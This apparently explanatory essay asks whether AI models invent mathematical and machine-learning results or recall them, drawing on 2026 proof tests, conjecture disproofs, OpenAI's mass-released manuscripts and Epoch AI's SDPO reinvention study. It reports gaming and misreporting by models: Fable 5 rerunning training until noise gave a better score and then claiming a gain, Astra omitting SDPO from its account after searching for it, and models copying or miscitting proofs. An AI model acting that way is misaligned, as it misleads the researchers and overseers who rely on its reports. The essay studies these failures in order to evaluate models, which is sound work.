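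Just before publication, they tried the questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. For two of the ten questions, they judged the best answer correct or essentially correct, and both had precursors in earlier papers. Question 9 was a fourth-order version of a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published for the third-order case in 2024. The model's proof differed from Kileel's, and the prompt had told the model not to search the web, but it may have learned the earlier paper in training. On question 10, the model found a faster method than that of the contributor, Tamara Kolda. Kolda then searched for the main idea and found it in an earlier paper.

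The failures also suggest that the models relied on known work. Martin Hairer's homepage had a very short sketch of a proof for question 1, and ChatGPT quoted it as if it were a detailed proof. On question 3, the models often replaced the polynomials in the question with related ones for which someone had already solved the problem. This resembles answering 260 to the sheep problem when Seattle has 30 sheep, because 260 is the answer to the original version, in which Seattle has 20.

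In a more formal second round in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call public models many times) on ten new problems. At least two specialists graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

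Three systems solved Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, and all of them adapted his published proof of a similar theorem. One solution followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The theorem was new, so a grader who checked only for novelty and correctness would have missed the copying. But the second half of that solution contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

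Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, gave the best evidence of inference. One system used a known lemma differently from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof correct and novel.

The referees complained about missing citations in many solutions, but a system may omit a citation either because it copied an argument without credit or because it found the argument independently. On Problem 1, two systems used arguments similar to published ones, and the referees could not tell whether the systems had known that work. On Problem 3, one system relied on a criterion that was a special case of a known conjecture, apparently without noticing the connection. A published theorem about that conjecture would have let it settle further cases, and a system working from that literature would probably have used it. This is some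 evidence that the system found the criterion independently.

A citation does not prove copying either. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper does not contain that theorem.

### Open conjectures settled in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. Larger grids have more such pairs if we scale them so that a very common distance, rather than the spacing, equals 1. For example, points 5 steps apart along a row are as far apart as points separated by 3 steps across and 4 up, so making that distance the unit counts both kinds of pair.

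Erdős used this idea to show that some arrangements have at least

n^(1 + c ÷ log log n)

pairs, for some constant *c*. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number can't exceed a constant times n^(4/3), which left a wide gap. The literature therefore contained the grids, the upper bound and Erdős's expectation that grids were close to the best possible. The model added a proof that some arrangements exceed his conjectured limit.

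Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Specialists had followed the problem for 80 years, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked a published solution. Repeating the expectation in the literature would have led a model to the opposite result. Quanta Magazine notes that the model was general-purpose and solved the problem in one shot. This is also evidence against a large search over many attempts. The model may still have built its proof from known theorems, but if so, it had to find a combination that others had missed.

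The second result is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by July 2026 with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the map. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions.

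Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. To verify it, one calculates the determinant and checks that two different points land in the same place. Blind search is hopeless because there are too many maps to try. Three polynomials in three variables with degrees of up to 7 have 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps. Tao's remark does not rule out a guided search, in which a model uses inference to choose a small, promising family of maps and then tests its members mechanically.

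On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. They put the share with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, at 42 percent. In November, the Xena Project counted complete Lean proofs for about 45 percent of the papers.

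A machine-checked proof is correct, but a copied proof would pass the same check, so the evidence against copying has to come from the state of the literature. Computing time is more informative about the role of search. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are the easiest kind of result to produce by searching through candidates.

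### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI applied the same idea to AI research by asking models to invent something people had invented only recently, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method published in January 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model only a single score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, to guide the model in more detail without a separate model as a teacher.

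*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. At similar training times, it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5 claimed a gain, but its method did not improve performance. The model had repeated near-identical training runs until random variation produced a better score.

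Sol's small gain apparently came from copying older methods. A model that has not seen one paper can still copy from others, so an answer that is new to the model may not be its own invention. This copying was hard to notice because the write-ups barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' reasoning showed that the models had used it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had more recent training data that probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the supplied code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorization.

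All four models got the same task, but it tested invention in the older two and largely recall in the newer two. Someone who compared only the scores could mistake Astra's knowledge of the paper for progress in inventing methods. Researchers therefore have to establish how recent each model's knowledge is. A developer's stated cutoff date helps but isn't enough, because an idea may circulate in talks or code before its paper appears. Traces such as Astra's search for "SDPO" are better evidence that a model knew of an idea, but their absence wouldn't show that it didn't.

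Knowing the method was not enough to solve the task. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model had not seen the answer.

When a question comes from an unpublished paper, there is no need to work out whether its answer was published before the model was trained. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Once the papers are public, later models can train on them, so the test can no longer rule out copying.

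### Selected successes and ordinary questions

The famous results of 2026 are the cases in which a model succeeded. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported results on about 9 percent of them, or 372. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but the selection affects how much we can learn about copying from a typical result. Suppose that 2 percent of the 4,000 had solutions that the people who listed them had missed. A model that excelled only at finding papers could then have settled 80 problems, more than a fifth of the 372. The true share may be far lower, particularly among well-known problems, but each result has to be checked for an earlier solution. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results,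 so outsiders can't see what the model drew on for the rest.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from a collection posed by human mathematicians. With random sampling, failures count as well as successes, and the success rate applies to the whole collection.

Even a perfect record on open problems would not show how the same model answers ordinary questions. A model that can disprove an 80-year-old conjecture can certainly calculate how many sheep three cities have in total, but that problem may have appeared many times in its training data, and the model may be repeating the memorized answer, 260.
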